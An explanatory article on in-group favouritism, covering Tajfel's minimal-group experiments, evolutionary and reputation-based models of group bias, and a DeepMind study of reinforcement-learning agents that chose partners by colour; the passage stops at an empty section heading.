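# In-group favouritism and coalitional bias in language models and interacting AI agents

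## In-group favouritism and three explanations for it in AI

In-group favouritism is the tendency to treat members of one's own group better than outsiders who are otherwise the same. People show it towards compatriots and fellow believers, and even towards strangers who share only a label that an experimenter assigned a few minutes earlier. Language models learn from human writing, and software agents built on them increasingly interact with one another, so researchers have begun to ask whether AI systems show in-group favouritism too and, if so, why. Much of this work borrows its method from a series of experiments that began in Bristol around 1970.

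### The minimal-group experiment

Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at the University of Bristol, wanted to find out how little it takes to make people discriminate by group. His first subjects were 64 boys aged 14 and 15 from a single school, according to *Intergroup Discrimination Experiments* on the website Age of the Sage. The boys guessed how many dots had appeared on a screen, and the experimenters told each one privately that he was an "overestimator" or an "underestimator". In another version, the boys chose between paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky, and the experimenters told them they belonged to the Klee group or the Kandinsky group. Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas explain in the textbook chapter *Minimal Group Effect* that the experimenters actually assigned the boys at random, and that no boy knew which group his schoolmates were in.

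Each boy then worked alone through a booklet, dividing money between pairs of other boys. The booklet identified each recipient only by code number and group, and a boy could never award anything to himself. He had to choose among fixed pairs of payments, so the experimenters could distinguish his possible motives. For example, the first option might give 7 points to a member of his own group and 1 to an outsider, a middle option 13 to each, and the last 19 to the group member and 25 to the outsider. A boy who wants the most for his group, or the most for everybody, picks the last option. A boy who wants to be fair picks the middle one. Only a boy who wants his group to come out ahead picks the first, since it gives his group member 12 points fewer than the last.

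The boys favoured their own group. Tajfel and his colleague John Turner report in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (1979) that fairness also influenced the boys' choices, but that when they favoured the in-group, they cared more about the gap between the groups than about the in-group's absolute gain. They treated outsiders worse even when generosity would have cost the in-group nothing. When dividing money between two outsiders, they strayed further from the largest joint payment than when dividing it between two members of their own group. The favouritism persisted even when the experimenters openly told subjects that they had been assigned to groups at random. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, found favouritism in every country they studied, though its strength varied widely.

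An early objection to the design applies to every later use of it, on people or machines. Because the instructions mention little besides groups, the subjects may have done what they thought the experimenters expected. Tajfel and Turner replied that the subjects' reports after the sessions showed no common idea of the proper way to behave. Only a tiny minority had guessed the hypothesis, and even they did not always act on it. Tajfel and Turner added that, even if the instructions did hint at how to behave, someone would still have to explain why the hint produces competition so much more easily than, say, a joint effort by both groups to get as much money as possible from the experimenters. The first half of this reply is much weaker for a language model, because its training text very probably includes descriptions of the experiment and its outcome.

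A more recent challenge is that favouritism may not require groups. Deschrijver and Ramsey (2025), in *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity*, told participants only whether a recipient had made the same arbitrary choice as they had, or had got the same result on a coin flip. Over seven experiments with more than 1,400 people in the United Kingdom, participants gave on average 43.1% more to the person who matched them, according to the blog summary *Random Similarities Can Invoke Discrimination*. In the 1970s, Tajfel had found that an openly random division into groups influenced people more than similarity did, so the new result does not rule out an effect of groups. It does mean that a preference for whatever resembles oneself can be mistaken for loyalty to a group.

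### Favouritism, hostility and coalitions

Out-group hostility means treating or describing outsiders less favourably than a neutral baseline. It is easy to confuse with in-group favouritism because both produce the same gap between group members and outsiders. A person who gives 15 points to a group member and 10 to an outsider may be favouring the member or penalising the outsider. We can only tell which if we know how many points they would give someone with no group.

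One economic game separates the two motives directly. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* (Everett, Faber and Crockett, 2015) describes a version by Halevy and colleagues in which players can put money into either of two pools. Both pools benefit the player's own group equally, but one also takes money from the other group. Players strongly preferred the harmless pool. This fits poorly with Tajfel's finding that boys wanted their own group to come out ahead. Part of the reason for the difference may be that Halevy's players had to take money from outsiders, while Tajfel's boys only withheld it.

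A coalition is a set of agents that act together for a shared gain, and an alliance is a coalition that lasts. Neither requires bias. If three players divide a prize by majority vote, two of them can agree to split it and leave the third with nothing, even though either would have accepted the third as a partner on the same terms. Favouritism can also occur without a coalition. The boys in Tajfel's experiments favoured their own groups although they could not communicate and had no agreement or common plan.

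### Two accounts of the human result

Tajfel and Turner's own explanation, social identity theory, is that people want to think well of themselves and draw part of their self-image from the groups they belong to. They judge a group by comparing it with others, so they try to put their own ahead on whatever scale is available. In the minimal-group experiment the only scale was money, which would explain why subjects gave up larger sums to gain a lead. An experiment by Turner and Brown with children fits this explanation. The children discriminated more against an out-group whose performance invited comparison with their own than against one whose performance did not, although they had no self-interested reason to treat the two differently.

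The evidence on self-esteem is less consistent. An experiment by Lemyre suggested that sorting people into groups can threaten their self-esteem and that discriminating restores it. But a 1998 review by Rubin and Hewstone, discussed in Rivera (2024), found better evidence that favouritism raises self-esteem than that low self-esteem causes favouritism. A later meta-analysis of 34 studies found more favouritism among people with high self-esteem.

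Toshio Yamagishi, a Japanese social psychologist, and his colleagues explained in-group favouritism as "bounded generalised reciprocity". In their account, people help members of their group because they expect help from the group in return, which requires no special affection for it. The reciprocity is "generalised" because any member may return the favour, not just the one who received it, and "bounded" because people expect this only within the group. They therefore have more reason to maintain a good reputation inside the group than outside it.

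Self-interest could explain the favouritism in the minimal-group experiment, even though no boy could reward himself. Each boy was also a recipient in other boys' booklets, and could hope that his own group would favour him. When Yamagishi's team repeated the experiment and promised some allocators a fixed payment, whatever the others decided, those allocators stopped favouring their group.

A sharper test is to tell the giver that the recipient is a fellow member, but not tell the recipient which group the giver is in. A giver who wants fellow members to do well still has the same reason to be generous, but one who wants returned favours or a good reputation has none, because the recipient cannot tell that the gift came from inside the group. Yamagishi and Mifune tried this in the dictator game, where one player divides a sum and the other has to accept the division. Givers favoured their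 own group only when they believed that others knew which group they were in. Yamagishi and Kiyonari found the same pattern in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players gains by not cooperating, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does.

These groups were all artificial. Everett and colleagues note that Ockenfels and Werner studied real university groups and found that people generally gave more to fellow members. The difference was especially large when the recipient knew the giver's group. Both motives seem to have influenced giving in that study.

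*In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) combined experiments on cooperation within and between groups and found a small to medium overall effect of d = 0.32. This means that average cooperation with group members exceeded average cooperation with outsiders by about a third of a standard deviation. If cooperation follows a normal distribution, a randomly chosen person facing a group member will cooperate more than a randomly chosen person facing an outsider about 59 times in 100. The effect was 0.42 in games where each player's outcome depended on the other's choice, and 0.19 in games where it did not, such as the dictator game. It was also stronger when both sides knew each other's group. So the expectation of return explains much of human favouritism, but some remains where no return is possible. The meta-analysis also attributed the gap to favouritism towards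 group members rather than hostility towards outsiders.

### How AI systems could acquire such a bias

A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of mostly human-written text. This produces a base model, which continues a passage in the style of the texts it learned from. Developers then train it further on examples of instructions with good answers, and usually on ratings of its own answers, to produce an instruction-tuned model, which responds helpfully to requests and declines some of them. In the first stage, the model can learn biases from what people write about rivals, foreigners and team-mates. The second stage can weaken those biases or merely hide them in the situations the developers thought to cover.

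Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent starts by acting more or less at random in a game or simulation, a program scores the results, and training makes actions that earn a high score, or reward, more frequent. Such an agent may never encounter human text, in which case any preference it develops for partners of its own colour cannot have come from that text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to make language models better at tasks such as programming, so a current model may be influenced by both human text and rewards.

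The imitation explanation is that AI systems favour groups because they learned to do so from human text. If so, models with different training data should differ in their biases, and editing the data should change those biases. The bias should also appear where it brings the model no benefit, as in Tajfel's point-sharing task, where a language model has no use for the points. And it should respond to the same cues that change human bias. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Pechar and Kranton, which found that reminders of loyalty or competition increased human bias in minimal groups, while reminders of equality reduced it. Imitation therefore does not predict favouritism in every situation, since human writing also contains plenty of praise for fairness.

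On the strategic explanation, AI systems favour groups because doing so earns them more reward. Favouritism should then appear even in agents that have had no human data, wherever it increases their reward, and should fade once they have had time to learn that it no longer does. The corresponding explanation for humans is bounded generalised reciprocity. Capuchin monkeys also share selectively with their own group, so text is not the only possible source of favouritism. However, Nakamura and Masuda (2012), in *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity*, point out that an individual who helps only its own group normally does worse than one who helps nobody, unless some further mechanism rewards the help. Evolutionary models propose several such mechanisms.

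Some group-biased behaviour has neither origin. In Nakamura and Masuda's own model, everyone judges everyone by the same standard, but information about reputations spreads only within each group. Under a strict rule that counts helping a bad person as bad, players help members of their own group nearly always and outsiders half the time, even though no one takes group membership into account.

Montrey and Shultz (2019), in *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism*, got a similar result by limiting memory. They simulated 1,000 players with random group labels. Each played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly with ten neighbours and learned from experience who returned cooperation. Cooperation settled at about 84%, both within and between groups. The researchers then had each player keep a separate record for every member of its own group but only one shared record for each other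 group. One outsider's defection now counted against that outsider's whole group, the innocent members retaliated, and cooperation broke down between groups but held within them. The players were not copying people and did not gain from the division.

An agent may also copy what it has seen others in the same setting do, or prefer text that resembles its own. Or it may respond to an experimenter's wording, much as Gerard and Hoyt, the critics Tajfel was answering, suspected Tajfel's subjects of doing. In all these cases the bias should depend on the immediate circumstances, so it should change when the agents observe different behaviour, keep better records of individuals or receive differently worded instructions, even if the training text and the rewards stay the same.

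The three explanations can be hard to tell apart in a language model. A model might favour its group because people in its training text do so, or because it has learned from the same text to expect group members to return favours. Yamagishi's test does not help much, because a model that favours its group only when the recipient knows the model's membership may be acting on that expectation or reproducing the behaviour of people who act on it.

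## Mathematical models of how group favouritism arises

Simulated agents that are not trained on text avoid this difficulty because they have no human behaviour to reproduce. If they come to favour their own group, the cause must lie in the rules of the simulation. Biologists, political scientists and psychologists have built many such models, mostly to explain favouritism in people and animals. Nearly all use a form of the prisoner's dilemma, in which one agent can help another at a cost c to itself and the recipient gains a larger benefit b. Each agent does best by accepting help and giving none, so a model of favouritism has to explain both why agents help at all and why they help only their own group.

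### Labels and local reproduction

Hammond and Axelrod (2006), in *Evolution of contingent altruism when cooperation is expensive*, simulated a grid of 50 by 50 sites whose edges wrap around, so that every site has four neighbours. Each agent inherits three traits: a colour (one of four), whether it helps neighbours of its own colour, and whether it helps neighbours of other colours. The last two traits combine into four strategies. A pure altruist helps everyone, an egoist helps no one, and a contingent altruist helps only its own colour, a strategy called ethnocentrism in related work. The fourth strategy is to help only other colours. Any colour can occur with any strategy, so an egoist can receive help from contingent altruists of its own colour without helping them in return.

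The grid starts empty, and each period has four stages. First, an immigrant with random traits arrives. Second, each agent starts with a 12% chance of reproducing and plays once with each neighbour. Each act of help lowers the helper's chance by 1 percentage point and raises the recipient's by 3. Third, agents reproduce with the resulting probability if there is an empty site beside them for the offspring. Offspring inherit their parent's traits, each with a 0.5% chance of mutating. Finally, every agent has a 10% chance of dying.

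After 2,000 periods, about 76% of the agents were contingent altruists, 13% were pure altruists, 9% were egoists and 2% helped only agents of other colours. Without selection, about 25% of agents would have had each strategy.

Regions compete mostly at their borders. Suppose that a blue contingent altruist and a red egoist compete for the empty site between them, and each has two neighbours of its own colour and strategy. The blue agent exchanges help with both neighbours, so its chance of reproducing is 12 + 2 × (3 − 1) = 16%. The red agent neither gives nor receives help, so its chance stays at 12%, and the blue region tends to expand.

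A blue egoist among blue contingent altruists does better than any of them, since with the same two neighbours its chance of reproducing is 12 + 2 × 3 = 18%. Egoists therefore spread in the region at first. But as they multiply, they become one another's neighbours and stop receiving help, and contingent altruists of another colour take over their territory. Hammond and Axelrod note that an egoist has more offspring than a contingent altruist in the same region, but that contingent altruists have more grandchildren on average.

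### Why a neighbour's colour is informative

Colour matters in this model because offspring settle near their parents and about 98.5% of them inherit all three traits unchanged. After some generations, a patch of blue agents consists largely of one founder's descendants. A blue agent's blue neighbour is therefore probably a relative with the same strategy, while a red neighbour probably descends from a different founder. Blue agents on the far side of the grid may share nothing with this family except colour.

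The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964 how close such a connection has to be. His rule is that natural selection favours helping if rb > c, where r is the relatedness of helper and recipient. It follows from a short calculation. Let p be the share of the whole population that carries the helping trait, and q the share of carriers among those who receive help. One act of help changes the expected number of carriers in the next generation by qb − c, because carriers receive a fraction q of the benefits and always pay the cost. It changes the expected size of the whole population by b − c. The trait becomes more common if carriers gain more than their present share of that total:

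qb − c > p(b − c)

This rearranges to b(q − p) > c(1 − p). Dividing both sides by 1 − p gives

rb > c, where r = (q − p)/(1 − p).

So r is 0 if helpers are no more common among recipients than in the population, and 1 if every recipient is a helper. It measures similarity in one trait and does not depend on kinship. With b = 3 and c = 1, helping spreads only if r is greater than 1/3. For example, if half the population are helpers, more than two-thirds of recipients must be helpers.

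Axelrod, Hammond and Grafen (2004), in *Altruism via Kin-Selection Strategies That Rely on Arbitrary Tags*, measured r in a similar simulation with the same costs and benefits. r started at zero because they had placed the first agents at random. After 25 generations it had reached 0.626 between neighbours of the same colour, well above the threshold of 1/3, and helping one's own colour spread rapidly. The clusters then grew, and neighbours inside a large cluster are often only distant relatives. By generation 2,000, r had fallen to 0.328, which is within measurement error of the threshold, so helping one's own colour stopped spreading before every agent did it. Between neighbours of different colours r was −0.047, or effectively zero, and selection removed the tendency to help them. In the end 76.6% of the agents helped only their own colour.

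### How much depends on the neighbourhood

Hammond and Axelrod also ran their model without colours, without keeping interaction and reproduction local, and with both features removed. They repeated some runs with helpers losing two-thirds of what recipients gained, instead of one-third.

| Version of the model | Altruists of either kind | Choices to help |
|---|---|---|
| Neither colours nor neighbourhoods | 4.6% | 4.6% |
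| Colours only | 22.0% | 14.5% |
| Neighbourhoods only | 74.4% | 75.3% |
| Both | 89.0% | 74.2% |
| Neighbourhoods only, costly help | 13.7% | 14.0% |
| Both, costly help | 68.0% | 56.1% |

Colours alone do little to sustain in-group favouritism, because egoists soon appear in every colour and colour no longer predicts how an agent will behave. In the simulation by Axelrod and colleagues, fewer than 2% of agents favoured their own colour when either offspring were placed at random or partners were chosen at random.

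It is less clear that favouritism makes these populations cooperative. When helping takes little from the helper, agents help in about three-quarters of their choices with or without colours. *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports that removing groups from the model increases cooperation. However, Axelrod and colleagues found cooperation in 91.0% of interactions with four colours and in only 15.6% when all agents looked alike. In their model, offspring could land further from their parents, which probably made nearness alone a poorer sign of relatedness and colour more useful. The effect of colours also depends on how much the helper gives up. With neighbourhoods only, altruists make up at least half the population as long as a helper gives up no more than 47% of what the recipient gains, and colours raise that limit to 78%.

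The way agents are linked can also decide the result. In *Evolution of ethnocentrism on undirected and directed Barabási-Albert networks*, Lima, Hadzibeganovic and Stauffer (2009) first repeated the simulation on a grid of about a million sites, and 77% of the agents ended up favouring their own colour. They then replaced the grid with networks in which a few agents have many links and most have few. When links worked in both directions, 71% favoured their own colour. When each link worked in only one direction, all four strategies stayed close to 25%, as would be expected without selection. This is probably because an agent that receives help along a one-way link cannot return it.

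How agents inherit their traits also matters. Hammond and Axelrod's agents clone themselves, but in *Cooperative Intergroup Mating Can Overcome Ethnocentrism in Diverse Populations* (Mouri and Shultz, 2015), each offspring has two parents, who can mate across colours if at least one is willing to cooperate with the other. Agents that helped everyone then outnumbered those that helped only their own colour, provided that the cost of helping was less than 40% of the benefit. They lost this advantage when agents could not mate across colours, when agents mated with random neighbours regardless of whether either would cooperate, or when mixed offspring counted as members of both parents' groups. In the last case, the population merged into a single group, so agents that favoured their own group had almost no outsiders to refuse to help.

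Trained AI agents seldom meet the conditions of these models. In a minimal-group experiment, the researcher assigns labels at random, so an agent cannot infer its partner's strategy from a shared label. This makes r zero, and rb > c fails however valuable the help. Copies of the same language model are a partial exception. They have the same weights and therefore much the same dispositions, so the name of the underlying model predicts behaviour better than colour ever does on the grid. But developers and customers decide how many copies run, and not normally according to how much the copies help each other. If a label happens to correlate with behaviour, an agent can learn to rely on it without inheriting anything, which is statistical discrimination.

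### Generosity and war

Hammond and Axelrod's contingent altruists decline to help outsiders but are not hostile to them. The economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles wanted to explain why people also attack outsiders, often at great risk to themselves. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), they simulated 20 groups of 26 agents, with values chosen to resemble the lives of hunter-gatherers before about 7,000 years ago. Each agent is either altruistic or not, and either parochial, meaning hostile to other groups, or tolerant. Only agents that are both parochial and altruistic fight, because fighting requires a willingness both to attack outsiders and to risk death for the group.

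In every generation each group meets another. The more parochial members the two groups have, the more likely the meeting is to be hostile. If it is peaceful, each tolerant agent gains a little from every tolerant member of the other group, and parochial agents gain nothing. The probability that a hostile meeting becomes a war equals the difference between the groups' shares of fighters, because evenly matched groups avoid fighting. For example, if fighters make up 60% of one group and 30% of the other, a hostile meeting has a 30% chance of becoming a war. If war breaks out, 14% of the fighters on each side die, and if the stronger group wins, three-quarters of the surviving losers die too. Offspring of the winners take their places.

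The surviving agents then play a game within their own group. Each altruist contributes 0.01 to a common fund, and each contribution produces a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 members share equally. The contributor's own share is less than 0.001, so altruists have fewer offspring than the other members of their group. Parochial agents also lose out because they miss the gains from peaceful contact.

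Neither parochialism nor altruism survives without the other. Parochial agents who are not altruists forgo the gains from tolerance but never win a war, while tolerant altruists support their group but do not defend it. When the traits occur together, the population settles into one of two stable states and occasionally jumps between them, sometimes within 200 generations. In the peaceful state, 4% of agents are parochial altruists and 24% of meetings are hostile. In the warlike state, these figures are about two-thirds and three-quarters.

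Even in the warlike state, a fighter would usually have more offspring if it gave up fighting, despite the greater risk that its group would lose. The trait persists because groups with many fighters mostly go to war against groups with few, so the survivors who share the gains tend to be fighters. This is the same principle as in Hamilton's rule, although close kinship plays no part, because the agents pair up at random within their groups and a quarter of them migrate in every generation. Larger groups and more migration reduce the number of fighters because they make the groups more alike.

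The death rate in the model's warlike state is plausible. War kills 3.6% of the population per generation, less than a third of the rate Bowles estimated, from archaeological and ethnographic evidence, for real societies of the period. Choi and Bowles have no evidence that genes for the two traits exist, and they write that applying the model to present-day behaviour would require adding cultural learning, because teaching can redirect or override human hostility.

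Group favouritism arises in this model through war in which the victors' offspring replace the defeated. A developer could create an equivalent by setting teams of agents against each other and overwriting the losing team with copies of the winners. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts each agent according to its own reward, does not include this replacement step.

### A single reputation for each out-group

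Favouritism can also persist in a population where nobody reproduces or dies. Yamagishi's account of bounded generalised reciprocity suggests this, because it explains favouritism by what group members expect of one another. *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* (Masuda, 2012) examines a mathematical version of this idea. Each round randomly pairs a donor, who may help, with a recipient. The population is so large that the same two agents never meet again, so nobody can return a favour directly. Donors earn a good or bad reputation, which influences how others treat them later. Members of a group know one another's personal reputations, while outsiders assign a single reputation to the whole group, much as people tend to see members of other groups as more alike than they are.

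Observers assign these reputations according to a social norm. The four best-known norms agree that helping a good recipient is good and refusing one is bad, but they differ over bad recipients:

- Under image scoring, helping a bad recipient is good and refusing is bad.
- Under simple standing, both are good.
- Under stern judging, refusing is good and helping is bad.
- Under shunning, both are bad.

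Observers in Masuda's model can apply different norms when a member of their own group meets another member, when a member meets an outsider, and when they judge another group by its conduct towards outsiders. He checked all 65,536 combinations of norms and behaviour to find which are stable, meaning that no single agent could do better by behaving differently.

Helping nobody is stable under every norm. Another 588 combinations are stable and leave agents better off than that, and each of them requires that b × r_in > c, where r_in is the share of encounters that take place within a group. This is because a good personal reputation benefits an agent only within its own group. One agent cannot change the reputation of a very large group, so outsiders will treat that agent the same whatever it does. With b = 3 and c = 1, more than a third of encounters must be within the group. The threshold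 is the same as on the grid, except that r_in replaces relatedness.

Masuda then discarded the combinations that a whole group of deviating agents could beat. In 270 of those that remained, agents always helped members of their own group. Their treatment of outsiders depended on the norms:

- In 18 combinations agents also help all outsiders. Observers mark down members of their own group who refuse to help someone from a good group, and they judge other groups by simple standing or stern judging.
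- In 12 combinations agents help outsiders half the time. Observers hold their own members to simple standing or stern judging, but judge other groups by image scoring or shunning, and as a result only half of all groups have a good reputation at any moment.
- In the other 240 agents never help outsiders, and refusing to help them does no harm to a member's reputation at home.

These counts show how many sets of rules lead to each outcome, but they don't measure how likely a real population is to adopt any of them. If observers must use the same norm in all three situations, the only remaining outcome is full cooperation, and the norm must be simple standing or stern judging. Favouritism in this model therefore depends on observers using different norms in different situations. It also lowers average payoffs. With b = 3, c = 1 and half of all encounters within groups, agents earn an average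 of 2 per round under full cooperation and only 1 if they never help outsiders.

No single norm makes both in-group favouritism and cooperation across groups stable. Masuda concludes that advising individuals to help outsiders is no use unless observers start judging members of their own group by how they treat other groups.

Nakamura and Masuda later dropped the double standard and instead confined information about reputations to each group. Under stern judging, a strict rule, their agents help outsiders only half the time. Under simple standing, the bias almost disappears. Agents help their own members only about 2 percentage points more often than outsiders if observers make mistakes 1% of the time and half of encounters are within groups. Stern judging is more fragile because one mistaken report can make two groups judge the same act in opposite ways, since each group thinks the other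 has helped a bad agent or refused a good one.

Masuda compares what an agent earns by following the prevailing behaviour with what it would earn by departing from it. His result does not depend on either of the two processes that biologists call group selection. In one, groups with high average payoffs replace groups with low ones, as in the model by Choi and Bowles. In the other, offspring tend to join particular groups according to their genes, which is mathematically the same as selection for helping relatives. Masuda's agents have no offspring and his groups do not compete. Because his model only compares payoffs, it cannot explain how a population comes to favour its own group, or which of the stable outcomes it is likely to reach.

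AI agents could meet Masuda's conditions, depending on the design of the system they use to rate one another. A marketplace that rated every agent individually by a single norm would rule out this kind of favouritism. One that gave all agents from the same company a single rating, and did not penalise them for refusing agents from other companies, would satisfy the main assumptions.

### Outsiders who all look alike

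In Montrey and Shultz's model, players favour their own group once they keep a single record for all outsiders. They learn only from what their own neighbours have done to them, so the favouritism arises without observers or gossip. The details of their learning rule explain both why cooperation begins and why it collapses between groups.

For each partner, a player estimates the probability p that the partner will cooperate if the player cooperates, and the probability q that the partner will cooperate if the player defects. It cooperates if it expects to earn more by doing so, that is, if pb − c > qb. A player without experience sets both probabilities at 1/2. With b = 3 and c = 1, it expects 0.5 from cooperating and 1.5 from defecting, so it defects, as does nearly everyone else. Each round of mutual defection lowers q. After five rounds, q has fallen to 1/7 and the expected gain from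 defecting is 0.43, less than the 0.5 expected from cooperating, so the player tries cooperating. If its partner's estimates have changed in the same way, both cooperate and benefit, and p rises to 2/3, which makes cooperation more attractive still.

This happens sooner when a player keeps a single record for all outsiders. About five of a player's ten neighbours belong to the other group, so the record can accumulate five defections in one round. Montrey and Shultz did see an early burst of cooperation between groups, but it did not last, because a single outsider's defection lowers p for the whole group, which sets off retaliation between the groups.

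The remedies that Montrey and Shultz tested work by limiting this chain of retaliation. A higher benefit from cooperation makes players more willing to try again after a setback. Dividing the population into more groups helps because fewer of a player's neighbours share a record. If every neighbour belonged to a different group, shared records would be as good as individual ones. Reducing the number of neighbours also helps when there are 20 groups, but with two groups, cooperation with outsiders fails even if each player has just three neighbours.

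Coarse perception is the least demanding assumption in these models and the one most likely to hold for AI agents. An agent built on a language model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, so its developers may have it summarise past encounters. If the summary reads "blue agents are unreliable" instead of naming the one that defected, the agent perceives its partners as coarsely as these players do. Storing a separate record for every partner avoids this. The effect also requires retaliation, so an agent that cooperates whatever its partners do would not start the chain.

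### Selection or learning

A mechanism for favouritism needs natural selection if agents could increase their own payoff by abandoning the behaviour. On Hammond and Axelrod's grid, a contingent altruist with two helpful neighbours could raise its chance of reproducing from 16% to 18% by becoming an egoist. Agents that learned from their own payoffs would make that change until nobody helped anyone. Choi and Bowles's fighters would likewise do better to stay out of the war. Favouritism survives in both models only because agents cannot learn and because successful families or groups replace the others.

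An agent in Masuda's model that stopped helping its own group would lose its reputation there and earn less. Learning would therefore preserve this kind of favouritism once it existed, though Masuda did not show that learners would arrive at it. Only Montrey and Shultz's model starts with learners who have no preference between groups and ends with favouritism. At every step, they replaced 1% of the players with newcomers who had random labels and knew nothing, so no successful strategy could spread by inheritance.

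Most AI agents learn from their own reward, so the mechanisms based on reputation and coarse records are more relevant to them. The main exception is an agent whose reward is the total earned by its team. Helping a team-mate raises that total by b − c, so it increases the agent's reward whenever b is greater than c, even if the agents are unrelated. Helping an outsider lowers the total by c. These agents would learn to favour their team because their developers had rewarded them for it.

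## Reinforcement-learning agents that choose partners by colour

In *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (2021), Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues at Google's DeepMind trained neural networks, without any human data, to choose rowing partners in a simple video game. They designed the game to study a bias that economists first described in the labour market.

In statistical discrimination, an employer who cannot observe how well an applicant will work relies on a visible trait that, in the employer's experience, has gone together with good work. In taste-based discrimination, the employer prefers one group even when it knows that two applicants are equally good. Both can produce the same hiring record, but reliable information about each applicant removes the reason only for statistical discrimination. Neither has to favour the employer's own group. For example, a purple agent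 that chooses teal partners because it has learned that they row well is discriminating against its own colour.

### The boat race

Six players share a river bank with three boats. Each boat has two seats, and nobody can row alone. Players earn rewards by reaching apples on the far bank. They have 65 time steps before each race to move around and pair up, then 230 steps to cross. Anyone who fails to cross in time is out for the rest of the episode, which lasts two or eight races.

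In the boat, each player can paddle or flail. If both paddle, the boat moves one cell every three steps. Flailing has only a 10% chance per step of moving the boat, but it works whatever the partner does, and it makes a paddling partner lose half a point. These incentives make the game a Stag Hunt, in which both players do best by cooperating but a player who cooperates alone does worst. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, nobody gains by defecting on a cooperative partner, so the main problem is finding one. For example, a sixth player who joins three paddlers and two flailers earns about 800 points on average by paddling and about 490 by flailing.

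Each player is permanently purple or teal, which is easy to see, and wears a badge of four dark or light pixels that identifies it for one episode only. A player can therefore judge others by colour or remember which badges belonged to good rowers.

### What each way of choosing earns

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues first calculated what four policies would earn over k races. R is the payoff when both partners cooperate, S is the payoff for cooperating with a defector, and ρ is the probability that the first partner cooperates.

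- A visual unconditional player always chooses partners of one colour and cooperates whatever they do.
- A visual reciprocator also chooses by colour, but keeps a partner who cooperates and replaces one who defects.
- An aware reciprocator chooses its first partner by colour, watches every boat during the first race, and from then on chooses only cooperators.
- An omniscient player knows who the cooperators are from the start, which gives the highest possible total.

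With R = 3, S = 0 and ρ = 0.5, they earn the following totals:

| Policy | Total payoff | 2 races | 8 races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual unconditional | k(ρR + (1 − ρ)S) | 3 | 12 |
| Visual reciprocator | kR − ((1 − ρ)/ρ)(1 − (1 − ρ)^k)(R − S) | 3.75 | 21.0 |
| Aware reciprocator | (k − 1)R + ρR + (1 − ρ)S | 4.5 | 22.5 |
| Omniscient | kR | 6 | 24 |

The second formula comes from counting the races in which a visual reciprocator rows with a defector. It would earn kR if it never met one, and each race with a defector lowers its payoff by R − S. It rows with a defector in race i only if its first i partners all defect, which has probability (1 − ρ)^i. The expected number of races with a defector is therefore (1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ)² + … + (1 − ρ)^k = ((1 − ρ)/ρ)(1 − (1 − ρ)^k). With ρ = 0.5, that is 0.75 races out of two, but only 0.996 out of eight.

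So tracking individuals earns more reward than judging by colour, and the advantage grows as the interaction gets longer. The visual reciprocator earns 0.75 more than the unconditional player over two races and 9 more over eight. It stops losing once it finds a cooperator, while the unconditional player loses an average of 1.5 in every race.

The visual reciprocator's advantage is smaller when colour reliably predicts behaviour. If ρ is 0.9, it earns 23.7 over eight races, compared with 21.6 for the unconditional player. Agents trained under these conditions therefore have little incentive to learn a better strategy.

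The formulas also assume an endless supply of new partners, whereas a player in the boat race has only five.

### What the trained agents did

To control what each agent experienced, the researchers first trained bots, each of which either always paddled or always flailed, and then stopped them from learning. Each training community had 20 bots, ten purple and ten teal, and ten of the 20 were paddlers. The 11 communities differed only in how colour was linked to behaviour. At one extreme every purple bot paddled and every teal bot flailed, at the other the reverse held, and in the middle community colour did not predict behaviour.

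A new agent, the learner, then trained in one community, with five bots drawn from it for each episode. The researchers used four learner designs, which combined one of two learning algorithms, A3C or the more advanced V-MPO, with or without an LSTM, a memory component that carries information from one moment to the next. They trained one purple and one teal learner for every combination of community, design and number of races. They then tested each learner over 50 episodes with unfamiliar bots whose colour was unrelated to their behaviour. The learner could not update its network during these tests.

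The discrimination index measures how much more a learner chose partners by colour than by behaviour. If a learner rows 25 times with purple paddlers, 25 times with purple flailers and never with teal bots, it scores 25 + 25 − 0 − 0 = 50. The purple and teal counts differ by 25 among paddlers and by 25 among flailers, while the paddler and flailer counts are equal within each colour. A learner that split 50 rows evenly between purple and teal paddlers would score −50. In simulations, random choice nearly always gave a score between −10 and 10, and choosing one colour whenever possible gave a score between 28 and 48.

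| Learner | Races per episode | Index in first race | Index in last race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 2 | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| Without memory | 8 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| With memory | 2 | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| With memory | 8 | 6.8 | 4.6 |

By the last race, learners without memory discriminated the most. Memory reduced discrimination over the course of an episode, and so did training on eight races instead of two. But these results are averages, and communities differed widely. Learners from the most biased communities all chose by colour in the test, some almost as consistently as possible. Even V-MPO learners with memory and eight races did not reliably ignore colour. Overall, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues found that the learners behaved most like the visual unconditional player, the least profitable of the four policies.

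The index also rose roughly in proportion to the bias of the training community, so even a modest reduction in that bias made the learners less biased. The theory instead predicts a sudden jump, because an agent that knows only the bots' colours does best by always choosing purple if even slightly more purple bots than teal bots paddle. The researchers suggest that the learners were hedging, since a weak correlation between colour and paddling across 20 bots often fails to hold among the five in a given episode.

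These networks had 128 memory units, which is tiny by present standards, and a current language-model agent could keep notes on five partners. The networks' trouble with badges is therefore weak evidence about what AI agents can do now.

### Why the habit persists

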